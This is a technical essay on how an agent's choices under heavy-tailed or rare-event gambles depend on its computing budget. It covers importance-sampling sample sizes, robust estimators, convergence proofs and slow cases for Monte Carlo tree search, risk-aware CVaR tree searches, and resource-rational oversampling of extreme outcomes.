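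Whether the agent eventually settles on one choice or keeps switching depends on the tails of the gains and losses. Suppose both follow power laws. If gains have an exponent of 0.5 and losses 0.8, the gains are heavier-tailed, and the agent eventually accepts for good. If both exponents are 0.5, the agent switches forever, even if losses of every size are ten times as common as gains of the same size. In that ten-to-one case, it has about a 6 percent chance of accepting at any given large budget.

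Sampling also gives the Pasadena game a value, though only in a limited sense. The chance of a payoff larger than x, in either direction, falls slightly faster than 1/x, so the probability that the sample average is close to 0.693 approaches 1 as the budget grows. An agent offered 1 util instead of playing will therefore very probably decline the game if its budget is large enough. But the average size of the payoffs, ignoring sign, is infinite, and gains and losses are well enough matched that the running average swings without limit in both directions. An agent that keeps adding draws will change its mind infinitely often, at longer and longer intervals. The chance that the sample contains a payoff big enough to move the average by more than 1 util is about 6 percent after a million draws and still 3 percent after a trillion.

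A best policy may not exist even when expected utilities are well defined. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which an agent should take a certain action eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. An agent that plans n steps ahead would schedule the action for the last step, and a larger budget would only postpone it. Wyeth and Hutter rule this out by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to utility.

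### How large a sample a rare outcome needs

When the mean is finite, *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows how many draws the agent needs to estimate it by importance sampling. Representative sampling is the special case where the proposal distribution matches the agent's beliefs.

Their answer depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, which measures how badly the proposal distribution covers the target, the distribution the agent cares about. D is the average, weighted by target probability, of the natural logarithm of each outcome's target probability divided by its proposal probability. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and large when the proposal rarely draws outcomes that are common under the target. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that about e^D samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided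 the logarithms don't vary too much around their average.

For a rare outcome of probability p, accuracy has to mean a small percentage error, because an estimate of zero is off by only p. The right target is then the agent's beliefs conditional on the outcome happening. Those beliefs give the outcome probability 1 and representative sampling gives it p, so D = ln(1/p) and the agent needs about e^D = 1/p draws. For a one-in-a-million outcome, that is about a million draws. This agrees with the chance of missing the outcome in all n draws, (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays near 1 while n is much smaller than 1/p. If the proposal draws the outcome with probability q instead, the agent needs about 1/q draws.

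In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) sharpen the result by finding the exact condition for accuracy. For representative sampling, the percentage error vanishes only if np grows without limit, so a budget that stays at a fixed multiple of 1/p is not enough. The typical error is about 100 percent when n is 1/p and 10 percent when n is 100/p. However, an agent can choose correctly long before its estimate is accurate. With a million draws, it usually accepts the good gamble, even though its estimate of the gamble's value is typically off by about as much as the gamble is worth.

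A suitable proposal distribution can greatly reduce the number of samples an agent needs. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so representative sampling needs around 65 quadrillion simulated sets of tosses. If the agent instead simulates a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time and corrects for the difference with weights, e^D falls to about 5, and 500 sets give a typical error of 10 percent. However, the agent has to know which outcomes to sample more often, which is easy to work out in this example.

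An agent also cannot reliably tell from its sample that the sample is too small. A thousand draws from the good gamble will almost certainly all be zero, so the estimate appears to have no error. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general version of this for the common practice of stopping once the variance calculated from the draws falls below a chosen tolerance. For any small tolerance, there is a sample size at which the draws will very probably pass this test, and that size is the same however hard the problem is. They also ran a simulation with up to a million draws, using a fair coin as the proposal and a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time as the target. The estimated error stayed fairly small throughout, even when the actual error was not.

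An alternative check is to measure how much of the total weight belongs to the single largest draw. This works better for many problems, but it can fail. Suppose the proposal distribution draws N outcomes equally often, while the target puts just over half its probability on one of them. Until that outcome is drawn, which takes about N draws, all the weights are equal and the sample looks excellent. Similarly, an agent that has overlooked one important hypothesis may see no sign of a problem in its sample.

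### Estimators that resist extreme draws

Statisticians have developed several alternatives to the plain average for heavy-tailed data, but none can detect an outcome that the sample doesn't contain. Lugosi and Mendelson present a proof that uses two distributions. Both give zero with probability 1 − p, but otherwise one gives a gain of c and the other a loss of c. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the n draws are all zero in both cases, so any method must give the same estimate for both and be wrong about at least one. A better estimator can reduce the influence of a lucky draw, but an agent with only representative samples still needs about 1/p of them.

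Median-of-means is the simplest of these alternatives. The agent divides its n draws into k equal blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the k averages. A single extreme draw can distort only one of these averages. If the draws have finite variance σ² and the agent uses about 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, its error is at most σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. The plain average has only Chebyshev's guarantee, in which 1/δ replaces ln(1/δ), so median-of-means gives a much tighter bound when δ is very small.

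The median of the block averages does not reflect a rare prize until at least half of the blocks contain it. A block of n/k draws contains an outcome of probability p with a chance of about 1 − e^(−np/k), which reaches one half when n is 0.693k/p. For a one-in-a-million outcome, that is 693,000 draws per block. An agent that uses 11 blocks therefore needs 7.6 million draws to have an even chance of accepting the good gamble, and an agent that uses 37 blocks, the number that corresponds to δ = 1 percent, needs 25.6 million. An agent that uses the plain average needs 693,000.

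In return for the delay, the agent makes fewer mistakes about the bad gamble. With 11 blocks, its highest chance of accepting at any budget is about 0.02 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for the plain average. But the method follows the majority of blocks, which can be wrong. If the prize is worth nine-tenths of its cost, an agent using a single block wrongly accepts up to 59 percent of the time, and using the median of 11 blocks raises this to 74 percent.

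The agent's eventual choice also depends on how the number of blocks, k, grows. If k is fixed, each block grows with the budget, and the agent eventually accepts the good gamble. If the agent instead fixes the block size at 100,000 draws and spends extra computing on more blocks, fewer than 10 percent of its blocks will contain the prize, and it will refuse the gamble however large its budget becomes. If k is the square root of the total number of draws, n, the agent starts accepting the gamble at about 480 billion draws. In the St. Petersburg game, dividing a million plays into a thousand blocks lowers the value the agent assigns to each play from around 20 utils to around 10.

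Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, study agents that repeatedly choose among options with heavy-tailed rewards. One of their estimators counts a draw as zero if it exceeds a cutoff, and raises the cutoff as the sample grows. For the good gamble, with δ at 1 percent and the right variance information, the agent discards every win before about draw 4.6 million. In general, it discards wins until draw ln(1/δ)/p. The size of the prize cancels out because a larger prize also raises the cutoff, so a mugger can't make the agent count the prize sooner by promising more.

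Taleb objects to robust statistics of this kind because a measure that barely reacts to an extreme event may leave out the most informative observation. The gambles support his objection, since the agent with 11 blocks refuses the good gamble at budgets where an agent using the plain average would accept it. The objection is weaker when the agent needs protection from a single extreme draw more than it needs an early answer.

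*Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019) describes a version of clipping for importance sampling, introduced by Edward Ionides in 2008, that replaces any weight above a ceiling with the ceiling. This usually reduces the variance and increases the bias. It doesn't affect outcomes that the agent deliberately oversamples, because their weights are below 1. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) reports experiments on estimating the value of decisions from past data, in which clipping had no effect when the weights were already below the ceiling and helped when they could exceed it.

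Clipping weights can lead an agent to the wrong choice when its proposal distribution draws a valuable outcome too rarely. Suppose a gamble costs 1 util and pays 10⁷ utils with probability 10⁻⁶. The prize is worth 10 utils in expectation, so accepting is the right choice. The proposal draws the win with probability only 10⁻⁸, so the correct weight is 100, but the agent clips weights at 5. As the number of draws grows, its estimate of the prize approaches 0.5 utils instead of 10. With a million draws, it accepts 1 percent of the time. Just below 50 million draws, where one win is still enough for it to accept, it accepts 39 percent of the time. Beyond that, its chance of accepting rises and falls as it needs two wins, then three, and eventually tends to zero.

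A ceiling that rises with the budget avoids this outcome. *Bayesian score calibration for approximate models* (2022) notes that clipped estimates still approach the right answer if the clipped share of the draws shrinks to zero as the sample grows. In the example, a ceiling of √n reaches 100 after 10,000 draws, long before the agent is likely to see its first win, so the clipping never affects its choice. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) notes that truncation lowers the largest weights, and smooths them with a fitted power-law curve instead. Like Taleb's method, this relies on the largest sampled weights to indicate what the missing ones look like.

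## Convergence theorems for Monte Carlo tree search

So far the agent has made one choice, after which the outcome has depended only on chance. In chess or driving, the value of an option also depends on what the agent does next, so the agent has to simulate sequences of its own actions. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) does this by simulating many sequences, building a tree of their average results, and using those averages to decide which sequences to simulate next. The budget n is now the number of simulated sequences, or trials.

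### How UCT searches a small tree

The standard form of MCTS is UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) describes three steps in each trial. The search moves down from the root, taking the highest-scoring action at each node. When it reaches a position it has not visited before, it adds the position to the tree and estimates its value, typically by playing random actions to the end. It then updates the average reward of every action along the path.

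*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives an action's score as its average reward plus a bonus of √(2 ln p / m), where p is the number of visits to the node and m is the number of times the search has tried that action there. The search tries untried actions first. An action's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it and grows slowly while the search tries other actions at that node.

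Suppose the agent can take A, which gives 0.6 utils, or B, which leads to a second choice between a bad continuation worth 0 and a good one worth 1. B is better because the agent can then choose the good continuation. If UCT tries A before B and the bad continuation before the good one, its first ten trials are as follows.

| Trial | Path | Reward | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
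| 1 | A | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |
| 2 | B, bad | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | B, good | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 6 | B, good | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 7 | B, good | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 8 | A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 9 | B, good | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | B, good | 1 | 0.6 | 0.83 |

After four trials, A scores 0.6 + √(2 ln 4 / 3) = 1.56 and B scores 0 + √(2 ln 4 / 1) = 1.67, so the search tries B next even though B's average is zero. An agent that picks the option with the best average chooses A if it stops by the fifth trial and B if it stops later.

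B's average is too low at first because it includes every trial below B, including the mistake in trial 2. The agent would not repeat that mistake, so the right value for B is 1. The average approaches 1 only as the good continuation takes up a growing share of the visits. After a thousand visits to B, about a dozen have gone to the bad continuation, and the average is about 0.99. The same thing happens at every level of a deeper tree, and Ramanujan and colleagues found that averaging can make early poor choices very slow to undo.

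### The 2006 proof and its repair

Kocsis and Szepesvári reported that UCT is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the correct values as the budget grows, and they bounded its error at finite budgets. The logarithm in the bonus comes from Hoeffding's bound. If an action's m rewards are independent draws between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is more than √(2 ln p / m) below the true mean is at most 1/p⁴. The action's score is therefore almost never below its true value, so the search can't go long without trying a good action.

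This reasoning works at the bottom of the tree. Higher up, the rewards come from a search that is still improving, so they depend on one another and tend to be too low at first.

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found the step where the 2006 proof fails. The proof requires large deviations in each node's regret to be exponentially unlikely, but the lemma used to show this applies only if the rewards have a form of independence that they lack. The step may be impossible to repair. Shah and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Audibert and others that large deviations are more likely than the proof allows, even when an agent chooses repeatedly among options with independent rewards.

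UCT may still settle on the right option even if its convergence proof is faulty. Coquelin and Munos point out that the bonus for a neglected action keeps growing, so the search returns to every node infinitely often.

In their repair, Shah and colleagues set the depth of the tree at H steps and make the bonus proportional to p^(1/4)/m^(1/2). This polynomial bonus grows much faster than the logarithmic one. After 100 million visits to a node, p^(1/4) is 100, while √(2 ln p) is about 6. In the small tree, a million visits to B would include about 27 to the bad continuation with UCT's bonus and about 940 with the polynomial bonus. The repaired search wastes more trials, but Shah and colleagues prove that it converges. They note that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used a similar bonus, proportional to √p/m.

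Their theorem bounds the gap between the search's average estimate and the true value of the starting position by γ^H × ε₀ plus a term of order n^(−1/2), where H is the search depth and n is the number of trials. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, which is below 1, and ε₀ is the largest error in the values assigned to positions at the bottom of the tree. Quadrupling the number of trials halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged. With γ = 0.9 and H = 20, the first term is about 12 percent of ε₀. If two options are close in value, the agent may therefore settle on the worse one however many trials it runs, unless it also searches deeper.

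The theorem assumes finitely many actions, a single best action at each node, and actions that always lead to the same next state. Rewards may be random but must lie between −R and R for some fixed R. With a discount factor of γ, the value of any plan is therefore at most R/(1 − γ), which is 100 utils if R = 1 and γ = 0.99. The bound on rewards excludes the St. Petersburg game, power-law payoffs and the hypotheses in de Blanc's proof, but it still allows muggers who promise less than this maximum. If paying such a mugger has higher expected utility than refusing, and the search goes deep enough, the limit choice is to pay.

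### The D-chain

A term of order n^(−1/2) can still be huge at any budget a real machine could have, because the order leaves out a constant factor. In 2007, Coquelin and Munos devised the D-chain, an example in which tree search takes an extremely long time to find the best option. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an oversight in the 2007 proof.

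In the D-chain, the agent can stop or continue at each of D steps. Stopping at once gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, and each step before stopping reduces the reward by another 1/D, so stopping at the last step gives nothing. Continuing all the way gives 1. With D = 32, the agent gets 31/32 for stopping at once and 30/32 for stopping one step later, so continuing looks worse than stopping at once until the search reaches the end of the chain.

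Suppose the search uses the bonus p^(1/4)/m^(1/2), which has the same form as the bonus in the repaired theorem, where p is the number of earlier visits to a node and m is the number to the next node along the chain. On the first trial that reaches the end, continuing must have scored higher than stopping at every step, although its average was at least 1/D lower. Its bonus must therefore have been at least 1/D, which gives p ≥ (m/D²)². Once the counts are large, each step back towards the root roughly squares the number of visits required.

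Near the end of the chain, the visit counts are too small for the squaring to matter, but they still at least double with each step back toward the root, because continuing has been tried no more often than stopping. For D = 32, the node ten steps from the root must therefore have at least 2²¹ visits, about two million. The minimums for the next five nodes toward the root are 2²², 2²⁴, 2²⁸, 2³⁶ and 2⁵², and the root is still five steps away. By Orseau and Munos's general formula, the total number of trials is at least 2^(2^(D − 2 − 4 log₂ D)), with the inner exponent rounded down. For D = 32 that is 2^(2¹⁰) = 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸.

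Trying every sequence of 32 two-way choices takes 2³², or about 4.3 billion, trials. A machine running a billion trials per second would finish in about four seconds.

The bound for plain UCT is far larger. Each step back towards the root requires at least e^(m/2D²) visits, and for D = 32 the formula nests 14 such exponentials. The first two alone give a number with more than 10²⁴ digits. Orseau and Munos also analyse the rule used by AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself. If AlphaZero initially gives both actions equal weight and its exploration constant is 2, the bound for D = 32 is 2^(2²¹) trials, a number with about 630,000 digits. In practice AlphaZero weights actions with a trained neural network, and a network that favoured continuing would shorten the delay.

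An agent using any of these searches on the 32-step chain would stop immediately at every feasible budget, and someone testing it would conclude that its choice had converged, even though in the limit it continues to the end. Stopping loses only 1/32 of a util here, but the agent would take just as long to find a final reward of a billion utils, because the reward can't affect the search until the search reaches it.

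The scale of the other rewards does affect the bound. If stopping gives 31, 30, 29 and so on instead of 31/32, 30/32, 29/32 and so on, the bound for the polynomial bonus rises from 2^(2¹⁰) to 2^(2³⁰) trials. Multiplying every utility by 32 doesn't change which option has the highest expected utility, but it does change how a search with a fixed bonus explores.

The D-chain is compatible with an error of order n^(−1/2). After 2¹⁰²⁴ trials, the search still underestimates the chain's value by at least 1/32. If the n^(−1/2) bound applies to this search, the bound's hidden constant must therefore be at least 2⁵⁰⁷. The bonus in Shah and colleagues' theorem includes multipliers that depend on depth, which could reduce the delay.

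Orseau and Munos point out that a search could easily avoid the problem by crossing off each ending after one visit. The D-chain has no chance events, so visiting the same ending twice gains nothing. Such a search would find the best ending within 33 trials, and the lower bounds would not apply to it. To keep the bounds, they suggest replacing the endings with a tree that branches forever, so there is always a reason to return to the same nodes. They do not analyse a version with chance events.

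Other searches avoid the long delay even when the tree branches forever or its rewards are random. Coquelin and Munos propose a larger bonus near the root. This gives a safe guarantee, but the search then tries both actions almost equally often for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even when one branch contains only zeros and the other only ones. Their Flat-UCB method gives each node the highest score among its children instead of an average, so bad continuations don't lower the score of a good one. For a given tree, the method's regret stays below a constant, which is larger when the tree has more endings.

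*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) presents a different algorithm, √LTS, which starts a separate search at every node and divides its effort among these searches according to weights. If each weight equals the reward at that node, a misleading reward receives only a limited share of the effort. √LTS solves the D-chain in at most (D + 1) × 2^D steps, or about 142 billion for D = 32. Orseau and colleagues caution that such examples don't show that √LTS is better than MCTS in general, particularly when there are chance events or opponents.

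They also show that a single attractive reward can slow down a search like AlphaZero's. Suppose a reward of 0.5 lies one step from the root and a reward of 1 lies 32 steps down the other branch. An AlphaZero-like search with equal weights on the actions needs at least about 2⁶⁰ search steps to find the better reward, while a search that works through the tree level by level needs at most 2³³.

Real problems are rarely as bad as the D-chain, but they can have similar features. In artificial game trees, Ramanujan and colleagues found that the time UCT takes to converge grows exponentially with the depth of the critical choices. They also examined 50 grandmaster chess games and found that 52 percent contained a position where an eight-move search and a two-move search disagreed substantially about the value of the best move. UCT played only about as well as an exhaustive two-move search, even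 with a strong program's evaluation of positions and 50,000 trials per move. AlphaZero's later success at chess shows that a learned evaluation and learned weights can make up for much of this weakness.

### Rare chance events

Later work extends the repaired theorem to actions with random outcomes. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) proves convergence for a search that replaces the ordinary average with a power mean, which can give more weight to high values. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) adapts Shah and colleagues' proof to searches that sample chance events according to their probabilities.

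In UCT, the exploration bonus affects only the choice of the agent's own actions. The search samples chance events according to their probabilities, so it has to try an action about 1/p times to find an outcome of probability p. If the action looks bad until that outcome occurs, the search will seldom try it.

The choice of exploration bonus matters in the good gamble, which has a one-in-a-million chance of 10⁹ utils. Suppose the search chooses between declining, worth 0, and accepting, which gives −1 on almost every trial. In n trials, it tries accepting only about 2 ln n times with UCT's usual bonus, but about √n times with the polynomial bonus. For an even chance of seeing a win, the search must try accepting about 693,000 times, which takes roughly 10^150,000 trials in total with the usual bonus and 5 × 10¹¹ with the polynomial bonus.

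| Method | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Sampling the gamble on every trial | 693,000 |
| UCT with its bonus multiplied by 10⁹ | 1.4 million |
| Polynomial bonus | 480 billion |
| UCT with its usual bonus | about 10¹⁵⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ |

Multiplying the bonus by 10⁹ works because the bonus then matches the true range of rewards, so the search divides its trials almost equally between accepting and declining. But the agent needs to know that such a large prize is possible before seeing one. The larger bonus also interferes with ordinary decisions. If two options differ by 1 util, the search divides its trials almost equally between them for roughly the first 10²⁰ trials. An agent that adjusts its bonus to the largest promise it has heard would therefore plan everyday decisions badly.

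With its usual bonus, UCT avoids the bad gamble, whose prize is only 10⁵ utils, more reliably than plain sampling does. In a billion trials it tries accepting about 41 times, so it has about a 0.004 percent chance of seeing a win. If it does see one, accepting looks excellent, and the search tries it repeatedly until the average falls below zero. UCT corrects overestimates faster than underestimates because it samples options that look good more often than those that look bad.

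Rare losses are easier to find for the same reason. In the Inverse Lottery, the ticket looks better than declining, so UCT tries it on most trials and has an even chance of finding the 1 in 10,000 loss within about 7,000 tries.

### Tree searches that target tail risk

All these searches aim to maximise expected reward, so with enough trials the agent accepts the good gamble. Searches with a different target can settle on a different choice. The most common alternative is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of an option's worst outcomes up to a chosen share τ of the total probability. With τ = 5 percent, this is the average result in the worst 5 percent of cases, and with τ = 100 percent it equals the ordinary mean.

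An agent that maximises CVaR refuses the good gamble at every budget, because it would lose 1 util in all of the worst 5 percent of cases (τ = 5 percent). Making the prize larger doesn't change this, so the agent can't be fanatical about gains. At this τ, any prize with a probability below 95 percent adds nothing to a gamble's CVaR.

Under CVaR, a loss whose probability is below τ counts 1/τ times as heavily as it does in expected utility, or 20 times as heavily when τ is 5 percent. Suppose an option pays 1 util except for a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100,000. Its expected utility is 0.9, and its CVaR at that τ is −1. With a thousand draws, an agent that maximises CVaR would probably never see the loss and would accept the option. With a large enough budget, it would refuse. More computing here moves the agent away from the choice with the highest expected utility.

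Such an agent ignores Bostrom's mugger, who promises a gain, but a large enough threat from Yudkowsky's mugger can still determine its choice.

*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves convergence for a search with a different target, the entropic risk measure −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βX)], where X is the payoff, E is the average over outcomes, and a larger β means more caution. This measure treats gains and losses very differently. With β = 0.001, a one-in-a-million chance of a prize adds at most about 0.001 utils, however large the prize is, while a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10⁹ utils counts almost as much as a certain loss of that size.

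*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) keeps expected reward as the goal but limits the CVaR of a separate cost, such as damage from crashes. Its algorithm, CVaR-MCTS, subtracts a penalty from the score of actions whose worst outcomes have too high a cost. The penalty grows while the estimated tail cost exceeds the limit and shrinks when the estimate falls below it. If the good gamble's only cost is the 1 util stake, and the limit permits that cost, this agent still accepts the gamble in the long run.

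Zhang and colleagues prove that if each node has had enough visits and the estimated tail cost is within the limit, the true tail cost very probably exceeds the limit only slightly, if at all. The number of visits needed is inversely proportional to the square of the tail's share of outcomes. With one type of cost, an allowed excess of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula gives about 148,000 visits per node for the worst 10 percent of outcomes and about 15 million for the worst 1 percent. They also prove that regret, measured against the best safe plan, grows no faster than about √(n ln n).

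The second algorithm, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin to each estimated tail cost to allow for error. The margin halves whenever the number of visits to a node quadruples. A W-MCTS agent can therefore reject an action on a small budget and accept it on a larger one simply because its risk estimate has become more certain. The guaranteed probability of staying within the limit depends on the initial margin, ε₀, as well as on the budget. It never rises above about 73 percent with ε₀ = 1, but approaches 99.9 percent with ε₀ = 2.

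Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithms in four driving simulations, with 30 runs of each. On the simulated highway, W-MCTS had an average cost of 0.24 in the worst 10 percent of cases, compared with 0.30 for CVaR-MCTS and 0.70 for ordinary MCTS. W-MCTS also earned about twice the reward of ordinary MCTS, 0.84 against 0.41. Ordinary MCTS optimizes only reward, so its lower reward suggests that it was still far from finding the plan with the highest reward. The new algorithms performed better on these tasks, but the comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from changing what the algorithm optimizes.

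*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) introduced two algorithms, CATSO and PATSO, that maximise the CVaR of reward itself. Ordinary MCTS stores only an average for each action, which isn't enough to calculate a CVaR. CATSO records how often results fall near each point on a grid of values, and PATSO stores the results themselves, merging the two closest when it runs out of space. To score an action, each algorithm draws a random distribution that is plausible given the stored results, calculates that distribution's CVaR and adds Shah and colleagues' polynomial bonus.

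Both algorithms apply CVaR separately at each step of the plan, which can be more pessimistic than applying it to the total reward. Suppose τ is 50 percent and the agent flips a fair coin twice, receiving 10 utils for each head and nothing for each tail. The worst half of the possible totals averages 5 utils, but the worst half of each flip is worth 0, so the step-by-step CVaR is 0.

Trinh and colleagues prove that the estimated value of the starting position differs from this step-by-step target by an error of order n^(−1/2). They assume bounded rewards, a finite depth, finitely many outcomes for each action and a unique best action at each node. CATSO's grid and PATSO's merging each add an error that doesn't shrink with the budget, and a smaller τ magnifies it. The proofs cover CATSO with a fixed grid and PATSO without merging, but the experiments used an adjustable grid and limited storage.

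The experiments covered five small planning problems, with 50 runs of each and between 10,000 and 100,000 simulations per run. After each search, Trinh and colleagues tested the chosen action 200 times and counted the catastrophes. The average counts at the largest budget were as follows.

| Problem | Catastrophe | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky Treasure | failed gamble | 119.8 | 0 | 0 |
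| Autonomous Vehicle | largest travel cost on a risky road | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Risky Shortcut | fall from a cliff | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Betting Game | bankruptcy | 21.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Guarded Maze | severe penalty from a guard | 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

The change of target is clearest in Risky Treasure, where the agent can take a sure 2 utils or pursue a treasure that yields 500 with probability 40 percent and −10 otherwise. The gamble averages 194 utils, and UCT takes it. CATSO and PATSO take the sure 2 because the worst quarter of the gamble's outcomes are all −10. They give up 192 utils of expected value, and a larger budget wouldn't change their choice.

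CATSO did no better than UCT at avoiding the largest travel costs in the driving problem, even though its estimate of the starting position's value was the most accurate of the algorithms tested. The theorem covers that estimate, but an accurate estimate doesn't guarantee that the search will recommend the safest action.

The dangers in these problems were also fairly common. The treasure gamble fails 60 percent of the time, and in Risky Shortcut's windy cells the wind pushes the agent towards the cliff 2 percent of the time. CATSO and PATSO draw chance events at their natural frequency, so even 100,000 simulations of a dangerous action would probably not include a one-in-a-million disaster.

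## Resource-rational analysis of which outcomes to simulate first

An agent with a small budget can choose which outcomes to simulate, instead of simulating chance events at their natural frequency as CATSO and PATSO do. Resource-rational analysis determines which outcomes are best to simulate, and how many simulations to run, when each simulation takes time.

### When one sample is enough

In *One and Done?* (2014), Vul, Goodman and colleagues consider an agent choosing between two actions, exactly one of which is correct. Given all the agent's beliefs, the better action is correct with probability p, but the agent can't calculate p. It can only draw possible worlds by representative sampling and check which action would be correct in each. After k samples, it picks the action that was correct more often.

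Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, the better one is correct with probability p, and every value of p between 0.5 and 1 is equally common. An agent that always chose the better action would be right 75 percent of the time, and one that guessed would be right 50 percent of the time. One sample gives 66.7 percent, three give 70 percent and five give 71.4 percent, so the first sample closes two-thirds of the gap. A few samples are enough to do this well because the agent only needs to know which action is likelier to be correct. Estimating p itself would take many more, and Vul and colleagues cite Bernoulli's estimate that "moral certainty" about such a probability requires more than 25,000 samples.

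In this analysis, the only drawback of taking a sample is the time it uses. Suppose an action and a sample each take one second, a correct choice pays $1 and a wrong one costs nothing. In 100 seconds, an agent can earn about $50 by guessing 100 times, or about $33 by taking one sample before each of 50 decisions, so it should guess.

If a wrong choice loses as much as a correct one gains, guessing earns nothing on average, so the agent should sample before choosing. If an action takes one unit of time and a sample takes a fifth of a unit, taking one sample per decision earns 0.28 utils per unit of time, and taking three earns 0.25. Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best whenever fewer than about ten samples fit into the time an action takes. They think a ratio near ten is realistic for laboratory experiments, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take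 a few hundred milliseconds. Letting the agent stop early once its samples agree barely changes the result, but adding options does change it. With up to 32 options, the best number of samples reached 75 when each sample took very little time.

Vul and colleagues use "sample" to mean an exact, independent draw from the agent's beliefs. Producing one may take a lot of calculation, so a budget of one sample is not necessarily a small computing budget.

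The recommendation to stop at one sample depends on the stakes and on how long sampling takes. If a wrong choice loses 2 utils instead of 1, an agent that takes one sample earns nothing on average, while an agent that takes three samples earns 0.1 utils per decision. When a sample takes a fifth as long as an action, the best number of samples rises from one to five.

Unequal stakes across possible worlds cause a worse problem, because the action that wins in most worlds may not be the better one. In Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver, playing is slightly better than declining in five worlds out of six and fatal in the sixth. An agent that draws one world will play five times out of six, which gives it about a 14 percent chance of dying each time it is offered the game. If it draws three worlds and follows the majority, it will play 93 percent of the time. Averaging the utilities instead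 of following the majority would fix this, but only when the sample includes the fatal world. Vul and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that an agent could draw high-stakes worlds more often than their probability warrants.

### Simulating extreme outcomes more often

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, develop this suggestion. In their version of Russian roulette, surviving is worth 1 util and dying costs 10⁹. An agent that uses representative sampling needs 51 samples to decline at least 99.99 percent of the time. For a one-in-a-million disaster, it needs almost 700,000 samples for an even chance of noticing the danger, just as it did for the good gamble's prize. (The chance of missing the disaster in n samples is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, not 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, as their manuscript has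 it.)

Their alternative is a form of importance sampling. The agent draws outcomes from a proposal distribution q and weights each sampled utility by p/q, where p is the outcome's probability. It then adds up the weighted utilities and divides by the total weight. Because it divides by the total weight instead of the number of samples, the agent only needs to know the weights relative to one another.

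To choose q, Lieder and colleagues minimise the estimate's squared error, which is its variance plus the square of its bias. For large samples, the squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/s² and the variance in proportion to 1/s, where s is the number of samples, so they concentrate on the variance. It is approximately

(1/s) × the sum of p² × (u − E)² / q over all outcomes,

where u is an outcome's utility gain and E is the expected gain. The proposal probabilities must add up to 1, so simulating one outcome more often means simulating others less often. At the minimum, shifting a little probability between any two outcomes makes no difference, which requires p²(u − E)²/q² to be the same for every outcome. The best q is therefore proportional to p × |u − E|, the outcome's probability times its distance from the expected gain.

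Suppose a risky action leads to a loss of 10⁹ utils with probability one in a million and otherwise has no effect. Its expected gain is −1,000 utils. The disaster is almost 10⁹ utils from this average, and the ordinary outcome is 1,000 utils from it. Multiplying each distance by the outcome's probability gives just under 1,000 in both cases, so the agent should simulate the disaster half the time. The same split applies to any gamble with two outcomes, because their probability-weighted distances from the average are always equal.

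The agent's chance of missing the disaster is now 2⁻ˢ instead of nearly 1. But when every sample is a disaster, the weights cancel and the estimate is −10⁹, a million times the true value.

| Samples | Misses the disaster | Estimates −10⁹ | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | −500 million |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | −250 million |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | −980,000 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a million | −2,100 |
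| 30 | about 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion | −1,080 |

A sample that contains both outcomes gives a much better estimate, about −1,000 times the ratio of disasters to ordinary outcomes. If the sample contains one of each, the estimate is exactly −1,000.

The agent therefore overreacts when its budget is small, and does so less as the budget grows. Suppose it can buy complete protection from the disaster for 5,000 utils, five times what the protection is worth. It buys 50 percent of the time with one sample, 25 percent with two, about 1 percent with ten and 0.1 percent with 20. If the price is 500 utils, half what the protection is worth, it buys 50, 75, 83 and 94 percent of the time with the same numbers of samples.

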